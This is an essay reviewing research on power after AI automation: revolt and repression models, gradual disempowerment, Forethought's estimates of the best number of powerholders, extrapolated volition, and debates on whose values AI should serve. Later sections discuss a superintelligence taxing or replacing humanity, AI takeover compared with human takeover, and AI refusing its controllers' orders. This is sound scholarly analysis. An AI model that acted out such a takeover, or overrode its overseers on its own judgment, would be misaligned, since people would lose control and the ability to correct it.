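Olson had pointed out that subjects rarely overthrow a ruler just because they would be better off, since each rebel bears the full risk for a tiny share of the gain. Acemoglu and colleagues get round this by assuming that taking part in a successful revolt is rewarding in itself. Each worker has an imperfect idea of how strong the regime is and joins in if success looks likely enough. If rebels risk nothing but their wages, the probability that the regime survives works out as

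labour's share of income ÷ (*β* × capital's share of income)

where *β* measures how attractive a successful revolt is. If *β* is 2 and workers get 60% of income, the regime has a 75% chance of surviving. If automation cuts the workers' share to 40%, its chance falls to 33%.

A single firm ignores this risk when it replaces workers, because its own decision makes almost no difference. A government acting for all the owners would take the risk into account. If it could only limit automation, it would choose the level that made total wages highest. Raising profits would not help, because any gain in the owners' income would make revolt more tempting by the same amount. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a story about the Roman emperor Vespasian, who rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it, so that the poor could keep earning a living.

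Owners would prefer to automate more and deal with the danger of revolt either by redistribution or by repression. Redistribution means taxing income to pay for a public good that workers would lose if they rebelled. Repression costs a fixed fraction *R* of output and leaves only a small chance *χ* of a successful revolt. As automation lowers wages, owners must redistribute more to keep workers from rebelling, and the tax rate rises towards 50%, while the fraction of output spent on repression stays the same. Automation therefore makes repression more attractive relative to redistribution, and owners who repress can safely automate further.

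In most versions of the model, society ends up repressive. It may start that way, or the owners may redistribute for a while and switch to repression once they have enough machines. Letting firms invent new kinds of work for people doesn't change the point at which owners prefer repression. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper, which would strengthen the result.

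### When redistribution survives

Once machines earn nearly all income, owners who redistribute pay half of it in tax and still face some risk of revolt, so they can expect to keep less than half. Owners who repress can expect to keep (1 − *χ*)(1 − *R*), which is 76% if repression costs 20% of output and leaves a 5% chance of revolt. The model's conditions imply that redistribution can last only if repression costs more than about half of output, and even then it may not last. In one example where repression costs 65% of output, the owners begin by redistributing and later switch to repression.

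Acemoglu and colleagues leave out threats so weak that redistribution could remove the danger completely. Extending their formulas to such threats gives a slightly better result for outsiders. Where a 10% tax would end any risk of revolt, owners would rather pay it than spend 20% of output on repression, and they would keep paying. But the payment shrinks with the threat, so if the threat were half as strong, a 5% tax would be enough.

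In this model, owners redistribute or repress only to prevent revolt, and both cost money, so they would do neither if revolt became impossible. They would automate beyond the point that maximises total output, because this would increase their own share, and workers would earn less than they would in an unregulated market. Workers would face neglect rather than violence, and would have no public services.

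Democracy doesn't solve the problem in the model. When workers have a majority, they vote for the highest tax they can collect, but owners can pay for a coup and then repress the workers. With the same 20% and 5%, owners with enough machines would overthrow any democracy that could tax them at more than 24%. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that owners can act together, that their coup succeeds, and that they don't object to a dictatorship if it makes them richer. Real owners disagree with one another, and some like living in a democracy.

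The historical examples that Acemoglu and colleagues give are also mixed. When Mexican miners feared losing their jobs, the state used force. The American authorities responded to coal strikes in 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers, and Brazil combined the two approaches in response to land protests in the 1990s. Acemoglu and colleagues call their paper a first step and say systematic evidence would be very valuable.

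### Owners who need customers

People often argue that owners of AI will have to share their income because otherwise nobody could buy what they sell. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, worked out when this would be true. In the model, people buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. An "oligarch" owns the modern way of producing each good. AI replaces all the skilled workers, so the middle class disappears, and many of the more luxurious goods lose their market as a result.

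The oligarchs disagree about what to do. Suppose each good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make, and each worker earns 20. The owners of the first 20 goods can already sell to everyone, so they want no redistribution. The owner of the 25th good wants a 40% tax on profits to pay for a basic income, which is just enough for workers to afford 25 goods. The owner of the 30th wants 67%. If governments can't collect that much, the owners of luxuries may try to block AI instead, to keep their middle-class customers.

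Workers get a basic income if a luxury producer has the deciding say. If oligarchs instead compete by lobbying, producers of necessities are willing to pay more than luxury producers, and they can push redistribution down to zero.

In the same example, owners as a group have no reason to accept the customer argument. With no tax, 20 goods each bring in a profit of 0.5 per worker, for a total of 10. With a 40% tax, 25 goods each bring in 0.3 after tax, for a total of 7.5. An individual owner may gain because everyone else helps pay for that owner's customers, but owners as a group can't get richer by giving people money and then earning part of it back.

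Workers in Saint-Paul's model also earn some income from unskilled labour. If that income fell to zero, the model implies that they could afford no goods at any tax rate. The basic income is funded by a tax on profits from sales to workers, so if workers had no other income, there would be no profits to tax. In reality, owners could sell to one another or use their machines to make what they wanted. A basic income to keep up demand therefore makes most sense in a partly automated economy where makers of mass-market luxuries have a lot of political influence. It is much less reliable once owners have little use for customers.

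### An AI that needs people

The stationary bandit logic could also apply to an AI that nobody controls. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses it to argue that a selfish superintelligence might not destroy or rob humanity. If several such AIs competed and people could move between them, each would have to treat people fairly well to attract them. A single AI with no competitors would have an encompassing interest in human output, so it would tax people as a rational autocrat does. Even an AI with no long-term stake might trade with people instead of stealing from them, because they could refuse to produce anything more. People would do worse in each case than in the one before, but the AI would not take everything in any of them.

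All three cases depend on people producing something that the AI wants and can't get with fewer resources elsewhere. An AI that is better than people at every task can still gain by trading with them, as a surgeon who types fast gains by employing a typist. But the AI, unlike the surgeon, would also have to decide whether the resources that support its trading partners would be better used to run more machines. If people's output is worth less than the land and energy they use, the AI would gain more by replacing them than by taxing them. This case corresponds to the last column of the table above, with an AI in place of the ruling group.

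### Losing influence without a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders can lose out without anyone deciding to stop looking after them. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Firms needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people chose to pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions can gradually stop doing what people want, even if every step looks sensible to whoever takes it.

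A firm that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies pays more attention to them than to voters, and if it slows them down, its country risks falling behind others. Problems in one area also make problems in others harder to fix. People who have lost their economic importance have less money to spend on politics, and if AI produces most of what they read and watch, they may find it harder to agree on what has gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with all of humanity, including the people who own the AI, permanently losing control.

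One objection is that an AI that really does what its owners want would help them prevent this. Shareholders could ask their AI whether the company was still acting in their interest, and voters could ask theirs which policies would reduce their influence. People would still have their property and votes while they were finding out, and they aren't usually willing to give up power once they can see that they are losing it.

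Kulveit and colleagues would answer that loyal AI doesn't remove competition. Owners might each learn from their AI that everyone would be better off if they all slowed down, but that slowing down alone would be ruinous. Whether people could escape that trap depends largely on how well AI helps them make and enforce agreements, and there's little evidence about that yet.

The objection is stronger for people who have more power to defend. Someone who owns a large part of an AI company has a lot of power and an excellent adviser to help keep it. But a person who has lost their job and owns almost nothing might learn from equally good advice that they have only a vote left to bargain with. It is therefore more plausible that most people would lose their influence this way than that everyone would.

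## The view that thousands of powerholders do better than a few

Herd's ruler shares because they care a little about strangers, while the rulers in selectorate theory share only with people they need. Most people fall in between. They would like the world to be a good place but care far more about their own projects. Forethought, a non-profit that researches the transition to superintelligent AI, argued in two 2026 papers that people like this would do much more good if thousands or millions of them shared power than if a handful held it all.

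Both papers judge a controlling group by how well the far future goes, and so mainly by how the group uses the matter and energy in space. They don't cover outsiders' wages or rights in the first decades after AI takes over the work, though powerholders' goals can include outsiders' welfare.

### Paying for things that everyone wants a little

Paul Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation director, explained the basic idea in *moral public goods* with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for the peasant. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so giving away a dollar is worth only a cent to the noble. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, each gives up one dollar but a thousand dollars reach the peasants, which is worth ten dollars to each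 noble. Every noble would therefore vote for the tax, even though none would give voluntarily.

Christiano called redistribution in this case a moral public good, meaning something that many people want for moral reasons and that benefits all of them no matter who pays for it. Protecting wildlife and preventing human extinction could be other examples.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, applies the idea to a society rich enough to settle space. In the main example, each person's satisfaction is

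*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is what the person spends on their own needs, *y* is what they spend on private projects that nobody else values, and *g* is everybody's combined spending on a good that everybody values. A private project might be running simulated copies of oneself. The shared good might be new civilisations full of happy people.

Suppose there is $100 trillion to spend and 10 billion people. The value a person gets from meeting their needs grows with the square root of spending, so a modest amount nearly satisfies them. The value they get from private projects and from the shared good is linear, so each extra dollar spent on either is worth as much as the last. But a dollar spent on a private project is worth five billion times as much to the person as a dollar spent on the shared good.

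| Who controls the $100 trillion | Own needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

An extra dollar spent on needs adds 1 ÷ (2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 once *x* reaches $400. Beyond that, an extra dollar adds more when spent on private projects, so the ruler spends $400 on needs and the rest on projects. If 10 billion people have $10,000 each and act separately, each also spends $400 on needs and the other $9,600 on projects.

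If they act together, a person who gives a dollar to the shared good knows that everyone else is giving one too. The resulting $10 billion adds 0.05 to the giver's satisfaction, twice as much as a dollar spent on a private project. Once a person has spent $100 on needs, giving a dollar also adds more than spending it on needs, so each person spends $100 on needs and gives the other $9,900. Each person's satisfaction rises from 260 to 505, even though everyone is as selfish as before.

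The number of people needed depends on how little they care about the shared good. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on it at a fraction *m* of a dollar spent on their own projects. If *N* people each give a dollar, each loses 1 and gains *mN*, so the deal is worth making only if *N* is at least 1 ÷ *m*. In the example, *m* is one in five billion, so fewer than five billion people would spend nothing on the shared good, however well they cooperated. If *m* were one in a thousand, a thousand people would be enough. This resembles selectorate theory's rule that public goods need a large winning coalition, except that here the powerholders may want the good entirely for other people's sake.

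Above this threshold, people's generosity makes little difference. In a group of a million, people who value the shared good a thousandth as much as their own projects would, after meeting their own needs, spend as much on it as people who value it a tenth as much. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that how altruistic future people are may matter less than which good they agree on.

### Why everyone has to be bound by the deal

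Suppose one of the 10 billion people keeps their $10,000 while everyone else gives. They still enjoy the shared good, and their satisfaction is 755 instead of 505. Everyone has the same reason to hold back, and if they all do, each person's satisfaction returns to 260.

People could sign a contract that takes effect only if enough others sign. One spiteful or confused person can block a contract that needs every signature. If it needs only 90%, each person may hold out in the hope that enough others will sign. MacAskill and colleagues considered a 90% threshold for 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. Each would sign with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract would take effect only about a third of the time, even though it would give each signatory $9 of value for $1.

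Contracts are more likely to succeed when the gains are enormous. Among 100 million people who valued the shared good a thousandth as much as their own projects, a contract would succeed 99% of the time. If they valued it only a hundred-thousandth as much, the chance would fall to 0.001%, even though success would still give each of them $900 of value for $1.

Advanced technology might create new ways to avoid contributing to a shared good. Someone who expected to be offered such a contract could alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about the good, and then nobody would have a reason to offer them the contract. Social pressure might get people to contribute in a group of a few hundred or a few thousand who know one another, but probably not in a group of millions.

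MacAskill and colleagues therefore favour governments that can tax people and spend the money on goods that voters choose. The drawback is that some people will have to pay for things they don't value. But without some way to bind everyone, spreading power out may achieve nothing. A million powerholders who each ruled a separate territory, with no government above them, might spend no more on the shared good than a single ruler would.

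### One devotee among thousands

Taxes that fund a shared good are one form of moral trade, an exchange that people make at least partly to improve the world by their own standards. Another form depends on people wanting different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of a majority who want a pleasant human society and a minority who want as much happiness as possible everywhere. If the majority take the Milky Way and the minority take all the other reachable galaxies, both get nearly everything they want.

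Trades like this don't work nearly as well between people who all want as much of the universe as they can get. If two of them already have half each, even a perfect compromise can only double what either of them achieves.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses the idea to estimate how many powerholders would be best. Its model starts with three types of people:

- Devotees want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. The paper calls them bodhisattvas, after the compassionate figures of Buddhism.
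- Rivals want distant galaxies just as much, but for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched wilderness.
- Easygoing people want a good life for humanity nearby and don't much mind what happens elsewhere.

Suppose the powerholders auction off space. Easygoing people bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, while devotees and rivals buy the rest cheaply. If there are *B* devotees and *R* rivals, each with the same amount to spend, the devotees get a fraction *B* ÷ (*B* + *R*) of the distant galaxies. The model assumes that the devotees have the right values, so it uses that fraction as the value of the future. Someone who sided with the rivals could do the same calculation with the two groups swapped.

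Let *p* be the rate of devotees among the people who might hold power, and *q* the rate of rivals. With *N* powerholders drawn at random, the expected value is

*p* ÷ (*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ]

The term in square brackets is the chance that the group has at least one devotee or rival. If it does, the devotees' average share is *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*). Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a devotee and another 1 in 10,000 is a rival. A group of 100 then has about a 2% chance of including at least one of either, and the expected value is about 1%. With 10,000 powerholders, the chance is 86% and the expected value is 43%. In a very large group, the expected value levels off at 50%. At these rates, the expected value for the two dozen or so people who lead the top AI companies would be about 0.24%, even if they were a random sample of humanity.

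The expected proportion of devotees is 1 in 10,000 whatever the size of the group. A single ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a devotee who controls everything, while a group of 10,000 has on average one devotee, who controls a ten-thousandth of everything. The larger group does better only because its devotee can buy a great deal that hardly anyone else wants, which they couldn't do if the group decided everything by majority vote.

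The scoring also explains how Herd and Forethought can disagree so sharply about a single ruler. In this model, a single ruler is almost certain to be easygoing. Such a ruler might give everyone alive a comfortable life, as Herd expects, and never use the distant galaxies. Herd would call that a good outcome, but it scores zero in the model.

### Adding people who would destroy everything

A larger group is also more likely to include someone who would ruin the future for everybody. That person might race through space to grab resources, wasting most of them on the way. They might also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached, or extort concessions by threatening to trigger it.

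If a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero, and destroyers occur at a rate *d*, the expected value becomes

*p* ÷ (*p* + *q*) × [(1 − *d*)ᴺ − (1 − *d* − *p* − *q*)ᴺ]

With devotees and rivals still at 1 in 10,000 each, destroyers at 1 in a million have the following effect.

| Number of powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
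| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 10 million | 50% | Almost 0% |

Adding people to a small group risks little, because the group probably has no devotee and would score close to zero without them. Once a group is large enough to have several devotees, new members add little except the risk of a destroyer. At these rates, the best size is about 26,500, with an expected value of 48%.

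The best number of powerholders depends much less on the rate of destroyers than on the rates of devotees and rivals. If destroyers were a hundred times more common, the best number would be about 5,500, and if they were a hundred times rarer, about 50,000. With destroyers at 1 in a million, the best number would be about 500 if devotees and rivals were each 1 in 100, and about 550,000 if they were each 1 in a million.

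Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do this much damage. Other powerholders would probably foresee the danger, and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. Herd's argument for concentration depends on a similar danger from AI that can invent new weapons, but Herd worries about the years when such AI first spreads. A destroyer who acted then could kill everyone before any auction took place.

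### Ten thousand to a million

Forethought's estimate of the best number of powerholders, 10,000 to 1 million, combines several rough guesses.

A devotee needs a strong commitment to doing good, a sound way of reflecting on it and the right moral intuitions to start from. Forethought guesses that 0.1 to 50% of people meet the first requirement, 10 to 50% of those meet the second, and 1 to 100% of those meet the third. Multiplying these ranges gives between 1 in a million and 1 in 4 people. Forethought expects rivals to be about as common, since they also care about distant galaxies and want a lot of resources. Under these guesses, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly the same amount of value until there are 100,000 to a million of them.

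If rivals are common, a few devotees can't achieve much, and the case for a large group depends on deals to fund shared goods. Forethought guesses that *m*, the value of the shared good relative to private projects, is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between one-millionth and 1. A thousand powerholders would then be enough in half of cases, 10,000 in two-thirds and a million in all of them.

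Destroyers lower the estimate. Forethought guesses that their rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. If so, adding powerholders to the devotee model stops helping at about 10,000 powerholders.

Even a group of a million would be about 1 in 8,000 people alive, so nearly everyone would still be outside it. Whether that's tolerable depends partly on whether the group shares security and a say in decisions with everyone else, and the estimate leaves out both.

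### Arguing with equals

Powerholders may also make one another wiser. Someone who took power alone might hear only from yes-men, as cousin_it feared, but equals can disagree more safely. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred, or from one like-minded group to several with different outlooks. The benefit would disappear if the powerholders avoided each other and spent their time with flattering AI.

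A larger group might also include someone with an unusual but important moral insight, perhaps about something valuable that nobody else has thought of. This person could have their AI develop the strongest version of the idea and present it to the others. An outsider with the same insight might lack the computing power to develop it, or be afraid to annoy people whose goodwill they need.

However, one very curious powerholder might have AI build the best case for every known moral view and invent millions of new ones, which would make most of these champions unnecessary. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, so the benefit of adding more powerholders would run out by about 10,000.

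A single ruler could do the same, if they wanted to hear the answers.

### Where the models could go wrong

The calculations treat powerholders as a random sample of the world's population, but members of real groups are usually much more alike. If 10,000 powerholders were split into 100 equal factions, and everyone within a faction had identical values, they would count as only 100 independent draws. The expected value in the devotee model would then be 1% instead of 43%. Forethought considers this a serious problem for small groups, such as employees who take over an AI company together, and a smaller one if power ends up with owners of capital in general.

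The rates of devotees and rivals are guesses, and another guess from the same organisation gives a much worse result. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that if 1 in *N* people has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, about 10 in *N* of those with roughly linear preferences would be altruists. This implies that around a tenth of all people would have roughly linear preferences. If most of that tenth were rivals and devotees were still 1 in 10,000, the expected value would level off at about 0.1% with only a few dozen powerholders. A larger group would then gain very little from having more devotees, and nearly all of its benefit would have to come from taxes or other deals.

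People may not have linear preferences. MacAskill and colleagues argue that very rich people will have satisfied their other wants and will spend nearly everything on whatever they can never get enough of. But many people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their money to good causes, regardless of what it would achieve. Billionaires give away the equivalent of about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. If future powerholders also give a fixed share, the total won't depend on how many of them there are or how well they can cooperate.

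If preferences are satiable, a single ruler can even be the best option. Suppose each person wants one unit of resources for themselves and would spend anything beyond that on the shared good. A single ruler with 1,000 units keeps one and spends 999 on the shared good. When the 1,000 units are split equally among 1,000 people, they give nothing if even a joint gift is worth less to each of them than what they would give up.

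Christiano's kingdom is a less extreme case. If one noble had the income of all thousand, that noble would be ten million times richer than a peasant, so a dollar would do ten million times as much good for the peasant. This outweighs the noble caring a million times less about the peasant, so the noble would give without any tax until the peasants had half of all income. A thousand nobles would together give the same amount if they could tax themselves, and nothing if they couldn't. MacAskill and colleagues found a similar pattern for several kinds of satiable preferences. People who can't cooperate spend the least on the shared good, a single ruler spends more, and many people who can cooperate spend the most.

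These results give Herd some support, since they show how a ruler with limited wants could do more for others than a crowd of people still trying to satisfy their own wants. But in the main example, a ruler with unlimited wants would spend nothing on others. Which kind of ruler is more realistic depends on what people want once they can have almost anything, and there is very little evidence about that.

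The value of the future may not be proportional to resources either. MacAskill has since proposed, in Forethought's *The Saturation View*, that each additional near-copy of an experience adds less value than the one before, up to a limit. On that view, filling galaxies with copies of one ideal life would be a poor use of the galaxies, and 10 billion people who each copied themselves would create more value than one ruler who did the same. One reader objected that, if lives of a certain kind of perfect bliss were already common enough, it would then be better to give one person the first M&M anyone had ever eaten than to give any number of people such lives.

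### When people agree on the wrong thing

Powerholders may share goals that are harmful. MacAskill and colleagues mention that a large coalition might fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers. In the survey on hell, more than a tenth of respondents in every country wanted some people to suffer forever. If a million powerholders had similar views, over 100,000 of them would want this, and they could pool their resources as easily as anyone else. MacAskill and colleagues expect such cases to be outweighed because most people's values aren't directly opposed, but they concede that people who care mainly about preventing suffering could lose out. Coordination also makes it easier to threaten a whole group with something that all its members hate.

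People may also prefer a smaller coalition to a larger one. Suppose each of a billion members of one nation values a dollar spent on its greatness as much as a cent spent on their own projects, and a dollar spent on humanity as a whole as much as a hundredth of a cent. If they each contribute a dollar to national greatness, each member values the combined spending as much as $10 million for their own projects. If all 10 billion people in the world each contribute a dollar to helping humanity, each member of the nation values the combined spending at only $1 million. The members would therefore rather build monuments to their nation, and people outside it would get nothing from the deal.

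### Cooperation with distant strangers

Even a single ruler might have trading partners if the universe is large enough. Suppose two identical computer programs must each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Neither can affect the other's choice, but both will choose the same thing, so a program that cooperates can expect the other to cooperate too. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) starts from this example and extends it to people and other beings who are too far apart ever to communicate but make decisions in similar ways. They cannot trade in the ordinary sense, but each one's choice is evidence of what the others will choose.

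If a ruler spends a dollar on something that only they value, similar rulers elsewhere probably spend a dollar on things that only they value, which does the first ruler no good. If the ruler spends it on something they all value, the others probably do so too. The ruler's dollar is effectively multiplied by

number of similar decision-makers who share the ruler's wider values ÷ number who share the ruler's private aims

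In the $100 trillion example, a single ruler would fund the shared good without any tax if the ratio were above five billion. MacAskill and colleagues think the ratio could exceed 10³⁰. Nobody could cheat, because a ruler who held back would have to expect the others to hold back too. The number of powerholders on Earth would then matter much less for funding shared goods.

The argument applies only to a ruler who believes that there are many such beings and accepts that evidence about their choices is a reason to act. Many philosophers instead hold that a choice should depend only on what it causes. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also argues that people's decisions are plausibly much more closely linked to those of beings who share their values than to those of beings who don't. The ratio could then be far too small to change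 what a selfish ruler does. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor disagree among themselves about how large it is.

Even if the argument works, the ruler would fund whatever goals distant minds share, which might be knowledge or survival for its own sake. Those goals wouldn't necessarily include the comfort of eight billion people on Earth. The argument makes it less certain that a single ruler would waste the universe, but outsiders could hardly rely on it.

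### Why the best number may be higher

Forethought thinks the best number of powerholders is probably above the range its models suggest, mainly because of what the models leave out. Concentrated power is unfair, and people often get it by illegitimate means such as coups. Those means also favour people with worse values than average, whereas the models assume powerholders are drawn at random. If the value of the future has diminishing returns, diversity is probably worth more than the models imply, because avoiding a future that neglects something valuable altogether becomes more important.

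If powerholders resemble one another, a group also needs more members to be as varied as a group of strangers. If they came in factions of 100 identical people, a million powerholders would be only as varied as 10,000 strangers. Adding more people from the same company or party wouldn't help much, so bringing in people from elsewhere may do more good than raising the total.

Forethought concludes that preventing small groups from seizing power with AI is more important than preventing broader forms of concentration, such as rising wealth inequality. In the devotee model, going from ten powerholders to 10,000 raises the expected value from 0.1% to 43%, while going from 10,000 to a million adds at most seven percentage points.

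## The view that an AI should serve shared values, not its controllers

On this view, no group is large enough to be safe with an obedient AI, so the AI should be value-aligned. If eight billion people controlled an obedient AI by majority vote, the majority could order it to persecute a minority it dislikes, and the AI would do so. Once AI does the work of the soldiers and clerks who might have refused such an order, only the AI itself can refuse it.

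### What humanity would want if it knew more

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that helping Fred means giving him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence do the same for all of humanity by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

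The process could change people's moral wishes too. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it's because Steve is dangerous. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred who hated less would be horrified by the plan, so the AI wouldn't count killing Steve as something Fred wants.

Agreement would depend on how strong and consistent people's wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a strong, consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60%. Stopping the AI from doing something would take less agreement than getting it to act. Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky decided that such rules shouldn't bind the AI at the start. Its first task would be to ask what humanity would want in place of the original program, and the answer might be completely different.

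Yudkowsky argued for including everyone because the programmers have no special right to decide for the species. He also thought they were likely to be wrong about something important, as most people in 1800 were about race, and that a fixed list of moral principles would make their mistakes permanent.

Including everyone could also remove a motive to fight over the AI. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who worry about their own errors and ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building a superintelligence. They would like to tell him to follow the Qur'an, but he would never listen. The best advice he might take is to distrust his present opinions and consult an improved version of all humanity, and they should then follow that advice themselves. Each side can expect a wiser humanity to agree with it, so neither needs to seize the project. This works only for people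 who doubt themselves, and someone who just wants to own the world would still have a reason to fight.

The proposal also assumes that people's improved wishes would be kind, and the survey on hell gives some reason to doubt this. Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to bring out the better side of human nature but said he was unsure, and nobody has a method for extrapolating even one person's wishes. A trusted person could inspect the outcome beforehand and veto it if it looked terrible. But that person might reject a good outcome out of prejudice, as an American from 1800 might have vetoed the year 2000 on seeing interracial marriage.

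### The common good principle

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler commitment called the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all humanity and serve widely shared ethical ideals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom thought cooperation would reduce the temptation to neglect safety in a race. He also thought people should start cooperating early, while nobody knows who would gain most from refusing.

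Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argued in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that, in fairness, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI should get a share of the benefits if it goes well, because she would bear her share of the risk that it destroys humanity. They also suggested that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Both options give a person control over one life on average, but the gamble is much worse for somebody who mainly wants to run their own.

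A member of the reading group objected that everyone would support the principle before superintelligence existed, but that whoever took the lead would stop sharing. This is a serious problem if the commitment is only a promise, but it would be less serious if developers had already built the commitment into the AI and couldn't easily remove it.

### Serving the operator or serving society

Researchers often describe an aligned AI as one that does what "we" want, without saying who "we" are. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals whatever happens to others, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. For example, a system is directly but not socially aligned if an engineer builds it to keep people on a social network and leaves it running after learning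 that it is making politics more polarised.

A perfectly altruistic operator would have the same goals as society. But Korinek and Balwit warn that such an operator would become a dictator if they misjudged what people want or if people changed their minds, a particular danger when no democratic process exists to correct the mistake. Herd's kind ruler could fail in the same way.

Society may not have consistent goals either. Suppose a third of voters rank three policies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, among methods of combining individual rankings that meet some mild conditions, only dictatorship always avoids problems like this.

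Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that an AI respect the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees. If nearly everyone prefers A to both B and C but people disagree about B and C, the AI must not choose B or C when A is available. If only B and C are available, the AI has no agreed ranking to follow.

Larger groups usually agree on less. Korinek and Balwit think humanity agrees on avoiding extinction and on keeping people involved in the most important decisions by autonomous weapons. It may also agree that AI shouldn't replace all human work unless people have enough to live on. Values this widely shared might prevent the worst abuses, but they would give an AI little guidance on how much tax to collect or how to divide up galaxies.

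Societies have mostly set rules for the people who operate AI, and relied on those people to make the AI comply. Korinek and Balwit want rules for the AI itself as well, since an operator who ignores the law might still use a system that follows it. Such rules can also be easier to enforce. For example, checking one lending algorithm for bias is easier than checking the private judgements of hundreds of loan officers.

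### Fair treatment of competing claims

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory shouldn't simply build it into a powerful AI. Reasonable people disagree about morality, and many would reject the theory however good the arguments for it. The AI would then impose some people's values on everyone else. Gabriel instead looks for fair ways to choose principles that people with different values could accept.

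One option is to start from values that many traditions already support, such as human rights. The right not to suffer violence has very wide support but would leave most of an AI's decisions open. Rights to food, housing and healthcare would give more guidance but have less support. People also agree on words more readily than on what they mean. A review of 84 codes of AI ethics found that many endorsed principles such as fairness and privacy but interpreted them differently. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa and South and Central America were poorly represented.

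Another option is to ask what principles people would choose for AI if they didn't know their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want people to keep some control, and might insist that it help the worst-off most. People could also vote on the principles, which would give the principles a legitimacy that a thought experiment can't. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, whichever method people use.

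*A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. It argues that telling an AI to be helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance when several people's interests conflict, and doesn't justify the AI's behaviour to those people. The paper argues that an AI should instead follow principles that come from a fair process. In the pension office, the minister has a claim to have lawful instructions carried out, and the pensioners have a claim not to lose their income because of how they voted. A fair process would probably let the minister enforce the paperwork rules but not use them as a punishment.

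### AI takeover and human takeover

An AI with its own values might go beyond refusing orders and take power. Davidson leans towards thinking this would be less bad than a human takeover. In early 2025, Davidson wrote that existing models were kinder, more patient and more honest than people, and attributed this to training. Evolution often rewarded selfishness, and people still benefit from it when they can get away with it. AI companies try to reward only good conduct, and can monitor a model's behaviour and even its reasoning far more closely than a society can monitor a person.

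Davidson also expected a much larger share of future training to consist of automated tasks such as programming, which reward success more than kindness. Training has since moved a long way in that direction. A commenter on Davidson's essay added that models have nothing of their own to lose in tests of generosity, so they may look more generous than they are.

The average person and the average AI also matter less than the ones who would seize power. Suppose people's moral character followed a bell curve with an average of 0 and about two-thirds of people between −1 and 1. Suppose AIs averaged 1 but varied three times as much, because nobody knows what values future training will produce. If every person and AI below −2 would seize power given the chance, the people who did so would average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6, so the AIs in power would be worse even though AIs were better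 on average.

Davidson thought this argument too simple. Whether an AI takes over may depend mostly on whether training has made it accept human control, and training could fail to do this even if it had given the AI good values in other respects. If accepting human control were completely unrelated to having good values otherwise, the AIs that took over would still average 1. Davidson expects people who seize power, by contrast, to be unusually callous.

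Critics replied that an AI takeover would show that the AI's alignment had failed, and that one failure makes others more likely. AI systems have often learned goals their trainers never intended. One that was supposed to recognise tumours in medical images learned to recognise the rulers in the pictures instead. A powerful AI with a goal as strange as that might have no use for people and could cause their extinction, which is permanent, whereas a dictatorship might eventually improve. But a dictator might discard most people too, as cousin_it warned.

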